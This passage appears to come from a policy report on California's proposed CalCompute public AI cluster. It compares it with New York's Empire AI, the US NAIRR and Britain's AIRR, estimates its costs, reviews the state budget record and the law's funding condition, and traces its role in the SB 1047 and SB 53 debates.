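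The consortium has a nonprofit-style board with 14 voting members and two advisory ones, according to Empire AI, and member institutions fill most of the voting seats. The chair is Tom Secunda, a co-founder of Bloomberg and one of the project's donors. The state is the largest funder, but Empire AI's *Governance* lists its technology office, NYSTAR, as an observer. The Legislature set the board's size and composition, and two of the member institutions are public university systems. But a donor chairs the body that decides what to buy and from whom, and California's statute does little to prevent that kind of influence.

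Only academics at member institutions can apply to use Empire AI. At Columbia, a project leader must hold a full-time post that allows them to lead research. Empire AI measures computing time in service units. An hour on an Alpha GPU uses one unit, and an hour on a Beta GPU uses two. The two machines supply 6.3 million units a year, and each institution gets 700,000. A new Columbia project can ask for up to 2,000 units at first, enough for 1,000 hours on a Beta GPU. Training one of the language models in Tice and colleagues' *Alignment Pretraining* would take about ten times as much.

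Equal shares give institutions with fewer projects more computing per project. HR&Advisors' *Empire AI Impact Analysis* (2025) counted 139 projects on Alpha by November 2025, including 34 from Columbia and 11 from the City University of New York. If those numbers held, each City University project could use about three times as much computing as each Columbia project. To copy the formula, California would first have to decide whether the ten UC campuses counted as one institution or ten.

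More than 300 projects were waiting when Beta opened, over twice as many as Alpha had served. If all 300 ran in the same year, they would average 21,000 units each, or 10,500 hours on a Beta GPU. The queue may overstate how much computing people would pay for, because many of them were used to getting it free. Mount Sinai's *New York State's Empire AI* told researchers that charges would begin in March 2026. The rate is now $0.50 a unit, and Columbia pays half of it for its own researchers.

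Mount Sinai's guide also notes that Empire AI had a small support staff and lacked the security controls needed for patient data, even with names removed, so some researchers could not use it at all. The medical school's own cluster, which meets the legal standard for health data, had more H100s than Empire AI at the time. According to Columbia's guide, part of Beta should be ready for sensitive data by early 2027. UC runs several large hospitals, so a California cluster that launched without these controls would shut out many of its likely users.

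HR&A, working for a support group called Friends of Empire AI, also estimated that Empire AI could add $266 million a year to the value of research in New York, a figure that California lawmakers may well hear. The consultants took the estimated research spending of three whole industries in the state, about $22.1 billion, and assumed that its productivity would rise by an extra 1.2 percent. The calculation leaves out the number of chips, so it would give the same benefit for ten GPUs as for ten thousand and can't be used to value a cluster of any particular size.

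### The National AI Research Resource

The National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) began as a pilot in January 2024. The National Science Foundation (NSF) and other agencies matched researchers with data, software and time on existing machines rather than building a cluster. Companies such as Nvidia, OpenAI and Microsoft provided some of these resources. The pilot was due to end in January 2026 but is becoming a permanent programme, according to Government Executive (2026).

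CPS-VO's *NSF Announces Funding to Establish the National AI Research Resource Operations Center* reports that the pilot had served more than 400 research teams by the time NSF invited bids to run the permanent version, with contributions from 14 federal agencies and 28 private partners. The UC CalCompute Coalition estimated that the pilot's shared computing power was equivalent to about 5,000 H100s. GovCIO Media & Research's *NSF Moves to Establish Permanent National AI Research Hub* describes the intended users as researchers at universities, nonprofits and smaller institutions.

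The successor has a small budget of its own, for coordination and support. NSF is giving the San Diego Supercomputer Center $35 million over five years, or $7 million a year, for the operations center it now leads, as Bruch (2026) reports. NSF says the center will coordinate the organisations that supply computing and run the national website where researchers apply. The center can't spend the award on machines, according to GrantExec's *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource*, a summary of the call for bids, so someone else has to pay for them.

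For that reason, nobody can work out a cost per chip for NAIRR from these figures. The agencies' machines also serve other users, and a company's donated computing time might be worth far less to the company than its list price. The arrangement also limits the programme to sharing what its partners choose to contribute.

California could build something similar by pooling the machines its universities already own, as CENIC AIR does on a smaller scale. This would be the fastest of the three models to start, though it fits SB 53's ownership clause badly. Finding an operator takes time, even for a programme that builds nothing. NSF posted its call, *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource* (2025), in September 2025, set a February deadline for full proposals, and announced the winner a year after the call opened. The consortium's report would only recommend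 an operator for CalCompute, so California would probably face a similar delay after the report.

### Britain's AI Research Resource

Britain built new machines and opened them to companies. Its AI Research Resource (AIRR) started with two clusters, Isambard-AI at the University of Bristol and Dawn at the University of Cambridge. In April 2026 Isambard-AI had 5,448 Nvidia GH200 chips and Dawn had 1,024 Intel chips, according to a minister's answer in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Each GH200 combines an ordinary processor with a GPU of the H100's generation. Cambridge has since added a machine called Zenith, built with AMD, Dell and Intel, according to the University of Cambridge's *Dawn*. Using several chipmakers makes the programme less dependent on Nvidia, though researchers may have to adapt their code to move between machines.

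Isambard-AI went from confirmed funding in late 2023 to general use in August 2025. Some researchers had been using a smaller first phase since late 2024. The University of Bristol's *Inside the UK’s most powerful AI supercomputer* says projects of this size usually take three to five years. Bristol saved time by putting the machine in prefabricated units that look like large shipping containers, on an existing research centre's site.

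The national government pays for nearly all of this. Isambard-AI cost £225 million. The UK government's *AIRR advanced supercomputers for the UK* puts total investment in Isambard-AI and Dawn at about £350 million by 2030. The government's *UK Compute Roadmap* (2025) commits over £1 billion more to make the AIRR 20 times as powerful by 2030, from 21 "AI exaflops" to 420. An AI exaflop is 10^18 operations per second in the low-precision arithmetic that AI can often use. Isambard-AI cost about £10.7 million per exaflop, and the expansion budget allows about £2.5 million per exaflop, so the government assumes the price will fall by roughly three-quarters. Part of the drop may come from chips that use even less precise arithmetic, which raises the exaflop count more than it helps most researchers.

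The universities operate the machines, but the government's science department and UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), a national research funder, decide who gets large allocations. The smallest awards, for people testing their code, provide up to 10,000 GPU-hours, according to UKRI's *Isambard-AI and Zenith AIRR supercomputers*. Small and medium-sized companies can apply for up to 20,000 hours to develop products before launch. A separate government investment fund gives each startup it backs as many as a million hours, according to the University of Bristol's *Isambard-AI supercomputer powers £500m UK Sovereign AI fund*.

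In 2026 the programme offered a further 8 million hours on Isambard-AI in one competition, described in the UK government's *AI open access call*. That is about a sixth of the 47.7 million hours a year that the machine's chips would provide if they ran constantly. Projects could request between 50,000 and 1.4 million hours, so six of the largest would have used up the full allocation. Applicants had to review up to five of each other's proposals, which saves the state from recruiting a large panel of experts. Officials then sorted the proposals into three tiers and could use a partial lottery to choose among the strong ones, which is an honest way to choose when reviewers can't reliably rank them.

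The British rules are also a possible model for admitting companies without paying all their project costs. In the open access call, the computing award could make up at most 70 percent of a small company's project costs for industrial research and 45 percent for work closer to a finished product, and the company had to cover the rest. California could use a similar rule to help show that free computing time for startups served a public purpose and was not a gift.

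Another clause lets officials pause a project to make room for urgent national needs. The CalCompute section no longer deals with emergencies, but the consortium could still recommend such a clause. Including it at the start would be easier than imposing it on researchers later.

Isambard-AI supported around 1,000 projects and more than 4,000 users in its first year, and every call for applications attracted more requests than the cluster could meet, according to the University of Bristol's *One year on, UK's most powerful AI supercomputer is driving breakthroughs*. These excess requests are better evidence of demand than New York's queue because they come from repeated competitions with written proposals. But the computing is free to users, which leads them to ask for more of it.

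### The three programmes compared

| | Empire AI | NAIRR | AIRR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public money | Up to $340 million in state capital, plus SUNY funds | $35 million over five years for operations; machines funded separately | About £350 million for the first two clusters by 2030; over £1 billion more for expansion |
| Private money | Much of the remainder of over $500 million, from donors and member universities | Contributions from 28 private partners | Companies are partners, but the government is the main funder |
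| Chips | 144 H100s, 48 H200s, 288 B200s | Mixed, equivalent to about 5,000 H100s | 5,448 GH200s and 1,024 Intel chips in April 2026; Zenith added since |
| Time to first users | 9 months on donated machines | Short, because the machines already existed | About a year for early users, under two years for full service |
| Who governs | Board made up mostly of member institutions | NSF, with an operations center in San Diego | Science department and UKRI; universities operate the machines |
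| Who may apply | Academics at member institutions | Researchers at universities, nonprofits and smaller institutions | Academics, public bodies and companies in Britain |
| Projects served | More than 130 on Alpha | More than 400 teams in the pilot | About 1,000 on Isambard-AI in its first year |
| Demand | More than 300 projects queued for Beta | No comparable figure | Every Isambard-AI call oversubscribed |
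| Share for safety research | No published figure found | No published figure found | No published figure found |
| Time for government evaluators | None in the yearly allocation | No published reservation found | Guaranteed, amount not stated |

### Safety research on these machines

Figures for safety research are lacking partly because of how the programmes classify their work. HR&A sorted Empire AI's projects into manufacturing and clean technology, life sciences, and digital technology, so a safety project could be counted under digital technology without being identified as safety research. One of the ten projects the consultants described in detail had an aim close to AI safety. In that project, Kilian Weinberger's group at Cornell was trying to make language models easier to control.

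Empire AI's allocation leaves no obvious room for outside evaluators. Its nine shares of 700,000 units add up to the full 6.3 million, so a safety researcher has to get time through a member institution. In November 2026, New York separately launched a safety centre at Binghamton University, where more than 80 scientists will study advanced AI, according to *New York launches AI safety research center at Binghamton University* (2026).

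Britain is the clearest example of reserving time on public computing clusters. Its 2025 roadmap guarantees dedicated computing for the AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models, so the institute does not have to wait for the next competition for computing time when it has a new model to test. University of Bristol's *AI Minister takes the stage with global tech giants* reports that the institute uses Isambard-AI to study the risks of such models.

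Other safety researchers in Britain have to compete for computing time. The priority areas in the 2026 open access call include fusion energy, medicine and quantum technology, but not AI safety. A safety team might have qualified under the broad heading of AI for scientific discovery, which covers new algorithms. Tice and colleagues did their work without a reserved share, and their 60,000 hours on Isambard-AI were only 0.13 percent of its annual capacity. The same work would still take up only 0.7 percent of a 1,000-chip cluster's annual capacity.

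A large, open machine can therefore support serious safety research without a quota. But reserved time alone would not fill California's gap in government testing, because SB 53 does not create a state body to do the testing.

### What one chip costs

The simplest estimate divides the price of a system by its number of chips. The table below assumes that a pound is worth $1.30, that a system lasts five years, and that users get 90 percent of the possible hours. Empire AI plans for about the same share, since its 6.3 million units are 90 percent of what its machines would supply if they ran nonstop.

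| System | Price | Chips | Price per chip | Price per chip-hour, before power and staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isambard-AI | £225 million ($293 million) | 5,448 | $54,000 | $1.36 |
| Empire AI Alpha | $14 million | 192 | $73,000 | $1.85 |
| Empire AI Beta | $40 million | 288 | $139,000 | $3.52 |

The Alpha figure is uncertain because HR&A's $14 million may cover only the original 104 chips, in which case each cost $135,000. Beta's price also covered the 60 machines with ordinary processors and more than 30 petabytes of storage listed in Empire AI's announcement, so each GPU cost less than $139,000.

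Adjusted for chip speed, Beta cost about $62,000 per H100 equivalent, only 15 percent more than Isambard-AI. Beta cost far more per chip, but each of its B200s does about 2.25 times as much arithmetic as an H100. Britain bought 19 times as many chips and probably got a better price for them.

Empire AI's fees are much lower than its costs. Members pay $0.50 a unit, or $1 for an hour on a Beta GPU, which is less than a third of the hardware cost alone. If they used every available unit, the fees would bring in $3.15 million a year. The Alpha and Beta hardware costs $54 million over five years, or $10.8 million a year, excluding electricity. A state trying to recover its costs from academic users would have to charge several times what New York does.

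### A price range for California

Two versions of a California cluster give a reasonable cost range. The cheaper one copies Bristol, with H100-generation chips at the British price and no separate cost for a building, assuming the £225 million included the prefabricated units. The more expensive one copies Buffalo, with B200s at Beta's price and a new building. The building's cost is estimated from Gamma's construction budget of $74.5 million for up to 15 megawatts of computing, or about $5 million per megawatt, according to Buffalo Rising's *Gilbane Invites Local Contractors to Empire AI Opportunities & Awareness Session* (2026).

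The other assumptions are rougher:

- Each chip, with its share of the other equipment, draws 1 kilowatt in the cheaper version and 2 kilowatts in the more expensive one.
- Cooling adds 6 percent to the electricity, as at Bristol, or 30 percent.
- Electricity costs 15 or 25 cents per kilowatt-hour.
- A 1,000-chip cluster needs 20 or 40 staff, and a 10,000-chip cluster needs 50 or 100, at $200,000 each per year including benefits.
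- Repairs and software cost 5 percent of the hardware price each year.

| Five-year cost, in millions of dollars | 1,000 chips, cheaper | 1,000 chips, more expensive | 10,000 chips, cheaper | 10,000 chips, more expensive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | 54 | 139 | 540 | 1,390 |
| New building | 0 | 10 | 0 | 100 |
| Electricity | 7 | 28 | 70 | 285 |
| Staff | 20 | 40 | 50 | 100 |
| Repairs and software | 14 | 35 | 135 | 347 |
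| **Total** | **95** | **252** | **795** | **2,222** |
| Cost per chip-hour | $2.40 | $6.40 | $2.02 | $5.64 |

A cluster of 1,000 chips would therefore cost very roughly $95 million to $250 million over five years, and one of 10,000 chips $800 million to $2.2 billion. The $2.2 billion figure is probably too high, because a buyer of 10,000 chips would expect a lower price per chip than New York got for 288. These totals exclude land, a new connection to the power grid, taxes, interest and replacement chips after five years.

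Most of the range reflects the choice of chip. After adjustment for the B200's greater speed, an hour of H100-equivalent computing costs $2.84 on the more expensive 1,000-chip cluster and $2.40 on the cheaper one. Both figures are close to what specialist clouds charge, so the cost comparison with credits again depends on how busy the machines are kept.

Britain's budget can be used to check these estimates. If the £350 million for Isambard-AI and Dawn covers five years of running costs as well as the machines, it comes to about $1.78 per chip-hour at the same 90 percent. That is a little below the estimate for the cheaper 10,000-chip cluster, which is plausible because the British programme pays less for power and staff than California would. But the government doesn't break down the £350 million, so the match could be partly luck.

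A cluster of 10,000 B200s would also be a much bigger building project than these totals suggest. At 2 kilowatts each, the chips would need 20 megawatts before cooling, more than Gamma's design allows. A few campuses might have space for 1,000 chips in an existing machine room, but 10,000 would almost certainly need a new site. New York's experience suggests that construction would determine the opening date.

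### What California could not copy

Empire AI's permanent home will run on hydropower from a state-owned utility, and Buffalo's cold weather will provide much of its cooling. A mild coastal site in California could also use outside air for part of the year, but its electricity would probably cost more. If electricity for the more expensive 1,000-chip cluster cost 5 cents per kilowatt-hour instead of 25, the five-year total would fall by about $23 million, or 9 percent. A one-sixth discount on the hardware would save the same amount.

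All three programmes started quickly because they had space for their machines or did not need new ones. But Buffalo had to make special arrangements for Beta's power and cooling, an Empire AI official explained in Route Fifty's *Empire AI is already making rapid progress in drug discovery* (2026). UC hasn't offered CalCompute a room in any of its computing centres. In July 2026 New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, paused some state permits for new large data centres but exempted research facilities such as Empire AI.

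A donor gave New York's Empire AI its first machine, which let it serve researchers before the state had bought anything. Private universities such as Columbia and Cornell then had a reason to pay in, because only members could get computing time. California also has wealthy donors and private universities, but none has publicly committed money on this scale to CalCompute. Selling memberships would also conflict with CalCompute's aim of reaching people who lack computing, since the institutions with the least could seldom afford to join.

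Britain's treasury can fund a programme through 2030 and absorb a £100 million mistake more easily than a state agency can. NAIRR depends on machines that federal agencies had already paid for. California might get some federal help through NSF's new State and Regional AI Infrastructure Hubs, which Hochul's office says follow Empire AI's example. A grant could lower the state's share of the cost, but California would have to compete for it, and the federal government could set conditions on who uses the machines.

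## Paying for CalCompute

California would have to fund a plan for CalCompute before paying for any machines. In 2025, GovOps estimated that the consortium and its report would cost $2.5 million. That is about 1 to 3 percent of the likely five-year cost of a 1,000-chip cluster. Nothing in the budget record suggests that the Legislature has provided the $2.5 million.

### The condition in subdivision (k)

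The last subdivision of the CalCompute section, (k), makes the section operative "only upon an appropriation in a budget act, or other measure". Most new California laws take effect on the January 1 after the governor signs them. The section, which the legal research site Counsel Stack reproduces in full, has no expiry date, so it can remain inoperative indefinitely.

The words "other measure" would cover an ordinary bill or a trailer bill, which changes state law to carry out the budget and can include its own spending. Funding CalCompute through the budget is easier because the state constitution requires only a simple majority in each house for the budget bill and its trailer bills. Most other spending from the General Fund, the state's main account, needs two-thirds.

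The appropriation must also be "for the purposes of this section". Money for another part of SB 53 would not count, so funding the manager and consultants that the Department of Technology requested for its own duties would not establish the consortium. GovOps also could not establish it by reassigning staff, because that would not be an appropriation.

Money given to UC to buy GPUs would be a harder case, because the section assigns planning, although its purpose is arguably public computing. Lawmakers could avoid the ambiguity by citing section 11546.8 in the appropriation.

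Subdivision (k) sets no minimum appropriation. Either $1,000 or $2.5 million would make the section operative, but with $1,000 the consortium would have a legal duty and almost no money to carry it out.

### The estimates from 2024 and 2025

The $2.5 million figure comes from the Assembly Appropriations Committee's analysis of SB 53 for its August 20, 2025 hearing. The figure covered expert contractors, infrastructure planning, and staff to manage the project, do research and write the report. GovOps could not break it down, but expected to rely on contract workers because the bill allowed so little time. The figure did not include the members' expenses, which the committee estimated at no more than the low tens of thousands of dollars.

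The committee estimated that the consortium would cost between the high hundreds of thousands and the low millions of dollars. The work might therefore cost well under half of GovOps's estimate, especially if a later deadline let the agency use fewer contractors.

The committee said the cluster itself could cost UC an "unknown but potentially significant amount". It called this a cost pressure, meaning spending that a bill makes more likely without requiring it. It added that private donations might cover some of the cost. A more precise figure would have been hard to give, since SB 53 doesn't say how large the cluster should be.

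The 2024 estimate for SB 1047's original plan was about $7.5 million for the first year, three times the $2.5 million figure. The lower figure mostly reflects a smaller task, since the $2.5 million would pay for a single report. The original plan, which lawmakers dropped before the bill reached Newsom, gave the Department of Technology the continuing job of getting a cluster built, with more costs in later years. Neither agency's list of costs includes GPUs.

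Other state projects suggest that GovOps's figure was reasonable but the timetable was too short. According to the April 2026 agenda of the California Senate Committee on Budget and Fiscal Review, the state's Office of Data and Innovation looked at five technology projects worth over $542 million in total. Planning cost an average of $3.1 million per project and took two and a half years. SB 53 allowed 15 months from signing to deadline, including the time to secure an appropriation and appoint 14 people.

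The office believes its methods could have cut the planning to six months. It said this while asking to expand the team that uses them, so the average is probably a more reliable estimate.

### The budget record

**2025–26.** On June 27, 2025, three months before he signed SB 53, Newsom approved AB 102, the *Budget Act of 2025*, which amended that year's main budget bill. Lawmakers funded a new education council in advance that year, but not CalCompute.

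Lawmakers amended the 2025–26 budget again in February 2026. Budget item numbers begin with an agency code, which is 0511 for GovOps. The list of amended items in GovBuddy's *AB 107* (2026) goes from 0509 to 0540, so the February bill did not change any existing GovOps item.

For 2026–27, the budget subcommittees' April agendas contain no request for money or staff for CalCompute. GovOps did ask for about $3.6 million and ten positions to set up an Office of Civil Rights under two other 2025 laws, and the Department of Technology asked for $408,000 to help write a guide to AI cybersecurity under a third. On April 28, Assembly Budget Subcommittee No. 5 held a session on the state's AI pilots and purchasing, with a GovOps official on the panel, but CalCompute was not on that agenda either.

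The Legislature passed the main budget bill on June 15, and it became law on June 29, according to LegiScan's *CA AB109* (2026). A second bill, SB 111, became law the same day. Its list of amended items also omits GovOps, according to LegiScan's *CA SB111* (2026), though a bill can add new items as well as amend old ones.

A related bill in June had proposed a new GovOps item, which its title identified only by number. It was probably item 0511-002-0001, whose contents appear in AB 113, another budget amendment that the California Legislature passed on September 1. The item provides $17 million, nearly seven times GovOps's estimate for the consortium, but all of it goes to other purposes:

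| Recipient or purpose | Amount |
|---|---|
| Inland Empire Community Foundation | $6 million |
| California Black Women's Collective Empowerment Institute | $5 million |
| Black Freedom Fund, for two programmes | $3 million |
| Training Institute for Leadership Enrichment | $1.5 million |
| Hispanas Organized for Political Equality | $1.5 million |
| **Total** | **$17 million** |

AB 113 also revises UC's main state funding of $5.43 billion. The first 20 numbered provisions attached to that money cover matters such as student food programmes, medical education and gun violence research, but not CalCompute.

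A trailer bill could also have funded the consortium. The most natural choice would have been AB 172, a state government bill on the June 29 agenda of the Senate Committee on Budget and Fiscal Review (2026). But the GovOps trailer-bill proposals that the committee had listed in May concerned grants to college faculty, federal student aid and data sharing.

Lawmakers may still have added a small sum somewhere else without discussing it in these hearings. The Senate Republican Fiscal Office's *2026-27 Enacted Budget*, a critical summary by the minority party's staff, counts more than $140 million for last-minute projects that no hearing had discussed.

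In May 2026, California Compute's *Primary Documents*, a page on the UC CalCompute Coalition's website, stated that the Legislature had not yet appropriated any money for CalCompute. The September amendment set a GovOps spending item at $17 million but did not fund the consortium. An unpublicised appropriation is unlikely, because CalCompute's supporters would have had good reason to announce it. The section is therefore almost certainly still inoperative in early December 2026, and the consortium does not exist.

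### A deadline in a section without legal force

Subdivision (k) suspends the whole section until there is an appropriation, including subdivision (f), which sets the January 1, 2027 deadline for the consortium's report. If the date passes without an appropriation, GovOps will not have broken the law, and nobody will be able to sue it for the report.

The Department of Technology's first review of the law's definitions is due the same day, but that deadline is binding because that part of the law takes effect without an appropriation. The department's funding request mistakenly gave the date as June 2027, but officials confirmed to Senate staff that the review was due on January 1.

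The state also keeps a public register of reports that agencies owe the Legislature. *Report Section 11546.8 of the Government Code*, the register's entry for CalCompute, gives the January deadline but doesn't mention the funding condition. In August 2026 the entry showed no filed report. This was weak evidence that nobody was working on one, since a consortium on schedule might not have finished by then either. If the entry stays as it is, the report will appear overdue from January 2 onward, even though none is legally due.

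If the Legislature instead provides the money in July 2027 and leaves the section unchanged, the section would become operative with a reporting deadline that had passed six months earlier. Someone could argue that GovOps no longer had a duty to report. But courts try to avoid absurd readings, and under this one the consortium would continue forever with nothing to do, because it dissolves only when it submits its report.

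California courts also usually treat a deadline for public officials as an instruction to act promptly. Officials who miss it normally keep both the duty and the power to act unless the law says otherwise, and SB 53 sets no consequence for a late report. A court would therefore probably decide that GovOps still owed the report and should deliver it within a reasonable time. The Legislature could avoid the question by changing the date in a trailer bill when it provides the money.

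### What the Legislature could do next

The next regular opportunity to fund CalCompute is the 2027–28 budget. Newsom's successor takes office in January 2027 and must propose a budget by January 10. The new governor's administration would also choose eight of the consortium's 14 members.

Lawmakers could act sooner by amending the current budget, as they did in February 2026. Either way, one paragraph of budget text would be enough to fund CalCompute. AB 113, for example, gives the state's health agency $1 million to work with UC on a study of changes in health insurance coverage. It lists the questions to be studied, exempts the contracts from the usual bidding rules and sets a deadline of March 31, 2027, so that the findings can inform the next budget. A similar provision for CalCompute would need to cite section 11546.8 and, ideally, come with a new deadline.

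Even then, a cluster would be years away. If the money arrived in July 2027 and the consortium took 15 months to finish its report, the report would be ready in October 2028. Lawmakers could fund construction in the budget that starts in July 2029. If the cluster then took a little under two years, as Britain's Isambard-AI did, it would open in 2031. If the planning took two and a half years, as it does for the average state technology project, the cluster would open in about 2032.

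The Legislature could save time by skipping the consortium and giving UC money to buy computers. AB 113 does something similar on a small scale by providing $6.5 million for a marine research vessel at UC San Diego. But without the analysis that SB 53 calls for, lawmakers would have to decide on their own how large the cluster should be and who could use it.

They could also delete subdivision (k). The consortium could then exist without new money, but GovOps would have to pay for it from its existing budget and would probably produce a less detailed report.

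### What others have started in the meantime

The private group that calls itself CalCompute is writing its own version of the framework report. It has asked donors for $13,700, with $3,700 for language models to help with research and writing and $10,000 for the rented compute described earlier. The total is about half of one percent of GovOps's estimate. Volunteer labor may account for much of the difference, though the group would also have far less money for outside experts.

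The group's outline covers all seven elements that SB 53 requires. The group planned to finish its work on existing computing, costs and funding in September 2026, and on governance and rules for users in October. The part on workers and partnerships was due in December, and the final report on January 1, 2027.

The law gives the group no "mandate" to write the report, although the group claims one. Its report would not fulfil GovOps's duty if the section later became operative, and donations to the group do not count as an appropriation. Legislators could still read the report, and a future consortium could reuse its research.

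The group is campaigning for a cluster and counts progress toward state funding as part of its success, whereas the official consortium would include people with less reason to favour building one. The group also strongly emphasises Californians' control over their own data, which the CalCompute section does not mention.

California's community colleges are asking the state for $21 million next year for their AI network. Their proposal says the network would cost a "fraction" of what commercial products do, according to a November 2026 CalMatters story that inewsource republished.

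UC's previous contract with OpenAI set a minimum price of $10 per user per month for ChatGPT. At that price, $21 million would buy a year of access for 175,000 people. Whether the colleges' network would be cheaper depends on how many people used it, how heavily they used it, and how much of the $21 million went to equipment that would last several years.

UC's plans for a similar system remain informal. KQED reports that California State University is in "initial conversations" with UC and the community colleges about working together on AI. All three still use commercial products.

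| | What it would provide | Who it is for | Money | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CalCompute under SB 53 | An official plan, and a cluster only if the state later builds one | Researchers, startups and others | $2.5 million estimated for the plan | Almost certainly no appropriation |
| The private group's report | An unofficial plan | Legislators and the public | $13,700 sought from donors | Final report planned for January 1, 2027 |
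| Community colleges' network | In-house AI services | Mainly students and staff | $21 million sought from the state | Request for next year |
| UC's in-house systems | Alternatives to commercial AI products | Mainly students and staff | No formal request | Under discussion |

The college and university systems would mostly run already trained models for large numbers of people. CalCompute's users would also need to train and modify models, which can occupy many linked chips for weeks. The two kinds of work could share a building, power supply and technical staff, so a UC data center might make CalCompute cheaper to add later. But the data center could also use space and money that UC might otherwise have offered to CalCompute.

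The community colleges may have an easier time getting state money than UC. Under Proposition 98, the state constitution reserves a minimum amount each year for schools and community colleges, which the Senate Republican Fiscal Office puts at $128 billion for 2026–27. The colleges could ask for a share of that money, while a cluster at UC would normally have to compete for the rest of the General Fund.

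### Where the money could come from

The General Fund could easily cover the consortium. The enacted 2026–27 budget spends $251 billion from the fund, so $2.5 million for the consortium would be about one dollar in every 100,000. A cluster of 1,000 chips would cost roughly $19 million to $50 million a year over five years. That is still a tiny share of the fund, but the spending would be harder to cut once people depended on the machines.

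The main objection is the state's projected deficits, which the Senate Republican Fiscal Office puts at $8 billion to $18 billion a year after 2027–28. Even small programs face scrutiny for this reason. The Legislative Analyst's Office, the Legislature's nonpartisan budget adviser, recommended rejecting $4 million a year for the California Education Learning Lab, which gives grants to college faculty. It argued that the lab duplicated work at the universities and that the savings would help reduce future deficits. CalCompute could face the same criticism, since UC already runs research computing centers.

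Much of the state's technology spending goes to its own operations. StateScoop reports that the 2026–27 budget includes $60 million for the state tax board to replace old systems and $560,000 to help procurement staff with generative AI purchases and other modernisation work.

**Taxes linked to AI.** Projected tax revenue over three years is $18 billion higher in the enacted budget than in Newsom's January proposal, and the Republican office credits the AI industry with propping up the state's finances. Supporters of CalCompute could argue that the state should spend some of this money on public access to AI. But revenue from an AI boom could fall sharply, and the cluster would still need power and staff.

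The state could instead set aside part of its new sales tax on certain software services, which should raise $450 million in 2026–27. About a ninth of that would cover even the more expensive 1,000-chip cluster. However, the budget already counts on this revenue, so lawmakers would have to cut other spending or replace the money.

UC could pay for the same cluster from its own budget, using less than 1 percent of its main state funding each year. But UC would reasonably object to spending that money on startups and researchers from outside the university, and the Legislature cannot simply order the Regents to run the cluster. UC's state funding is also less secure than its size suggests. According to the University of California, the 2025 budget postponed $129.7 million of it, or 3 percent of the base amount, until the following year. AB 113 itself directs the Regents to reduce the university's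 costs.

California often issues bonds to pay for campus buildings. Zinshteyn (2026), in *Newsom's final budget sends more than a billion dollars*, reports that lawmakers gave public universities more money in the latest budget but rejected bond measures that could have provided billions more for campuses. Bonds would suit a data center better than the chips inside it, because the state might take 30 years to repay a bond and the chips could need replacing after five. In the more expensive estimate for a 1,000-chip cluster, the building is only $10 million of the $252 million total, so bonds for the building would cover little of the cost.

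CalCompute could charge its users, an approach California is already trying with a public fibre-optic network that will carry internet traffic between communities. Internet providers and public bodies will pay to use the network, and their fees will go into a special fund for running, repairing and expanding it. But the Department of Technology expects to need leftover construction money to help cover operating costs in the early years, while the number of customers grows. CalCompute would probably need similar support early on. High fees would exclude the researchers who most need a public cluster, while low fees would leave the state paying most of the cost, as New York does with Empire AI.

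**Donations and federal grants.** Gifts could pay for machines but might give suppliers influence over the cluster, and federal grants could come with conditions on who uses it. Neither would make the section operative without action by the Legislature, but subdivision (k) does not say where the appropriated money must come from. If a foundation gave GovOps $2.5 million and the state accepted it, the Legislature could probably satisfy the condition by appropriating the gift. That would save General Fund money, but a private donor would be paying for the analysis behind a much larger public purchase. The risk of influence would be greatest if the donor sold chips or cloud services.

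## Whether CalCompute helped the bills politically

A bill that regulates AI companies may be easier to pass if it also offers something to universities and startups. There is fairly good evidence that supporters of SB 1047 and SB 53 included CalCompute to widen the bills' appeal. There is much less evidence that it won over particular groups, and almost no evidence that it changed legislators' votes or Governor Newsom's decisions.

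### Why the plan was in the bills

Senator Wiener presented CalCompute as part of SB 1047's case for innovation. He expected opponents to argue that the bill would hold back innovation, and at the April 23, 2024 hearing he called it "pro safety and pro innovation", according to CalMatters' transcript, *Senate Standing Committee on Governmental Organization* (2024). After describing the safety rules, he told the committee that the bill was "not just about safety" and turned to CalCompute, then to an advisory council for open-source AI and a requirement that cloud companies publish their prices.

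This is probably how a senator would speak if he were using the cluster to answer critics, but three weeks earlier Wiener had answered the same criticism without mentioning it. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), a staff analysis for the April 2 hearing, prints his response to concerns about innovation. He argued that the rules would cover only a handful of developers, whose models cost more than $100 million each, and that most AI startups would have no new duties. CalCompute appears in a separate statement, which said it would promote the AI industry's growth.

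The bill may also have included the plan because one of its sponsors wanted a public cluster. Economic Security California Action, the state affiliate of the Economic Security Project's advocacy arm, sponsored SB 1047 with the Center for AI Safety Action Fund and the youth group Encode Justice. Its main stated interest was competition. The headline of its announcement, *Landmark CA legislation would create 'public cloud' allowing equitable AI access* (2024), mentioned the cluster but not the safety rules.

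At the April hearing, the group's director, Teri Olle, told senators she was there to discuss market concentration, and she compared CalCompute to California's public investment in stem cell research. The Encode Justice witness spoke about safety and did not mention the cluster. Each sponsor argued for the part of the bill closest to its own cause. This is consistent with Wiener's wish for broad support, since combining several groups' aims in one bill is a common way to build a coalition.

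The early version of SB 53 suggests that CalCompute was more than a way to make strict rules easier to accept. Wiener left the rules on safety testing out of his new bill in 2025 but kept the cluster. If he had valued CalCompute only for making those rules easier to accept, he would have had little reason to keep it. In a statement printed by the California Senate Judiciary Committee that April, he connected the bill's two remaining parts by arguing that talented people need both resources and the freedom to speak. The bill's official subject line at the time began with "CalCompute".

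By August the bill's subject line was "artificial intelligence models: large developers". Wiener had added new duties for developers, drawing on a report that Newsom's expert working group finished in June. CalCompute and the whistleblower protections may therefore have given him an uncontroversial bill to move through the Senate while the experts worked. This is conjecture, and the whistleblower protections could have been enough without CalCompute.

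Wiener's office gave another reason for the plan that September, calling it part of "an industrial policy for AI". An industrial policy is government support meant to develop a particular industry. Wiener may have wanted to develop the AI industry for its own sake while also expecting the plan to make the bill more popular.

### Groups that liked the cluster

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a San Francisco group that defends civil liberties online, liked the idea of a public cluster much more than the rest of SB 1047. EFF's letter of March 26, 2024, *S.B. 1047* (2024), took a "support if amended" position. EFF could not support the bill as written and asked Wiener to amend it to focus on creating CalCompute.

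EFF argued that the bill left important terms undefined, including "unsafe behavior", and would punish developers for failing to predict how people might misuse their models. EFF also objected, on privacy grounds, to requiring private cluster operators to keep records. It thought the focus on future catastrophes drew attention away from harms AI was already causing.

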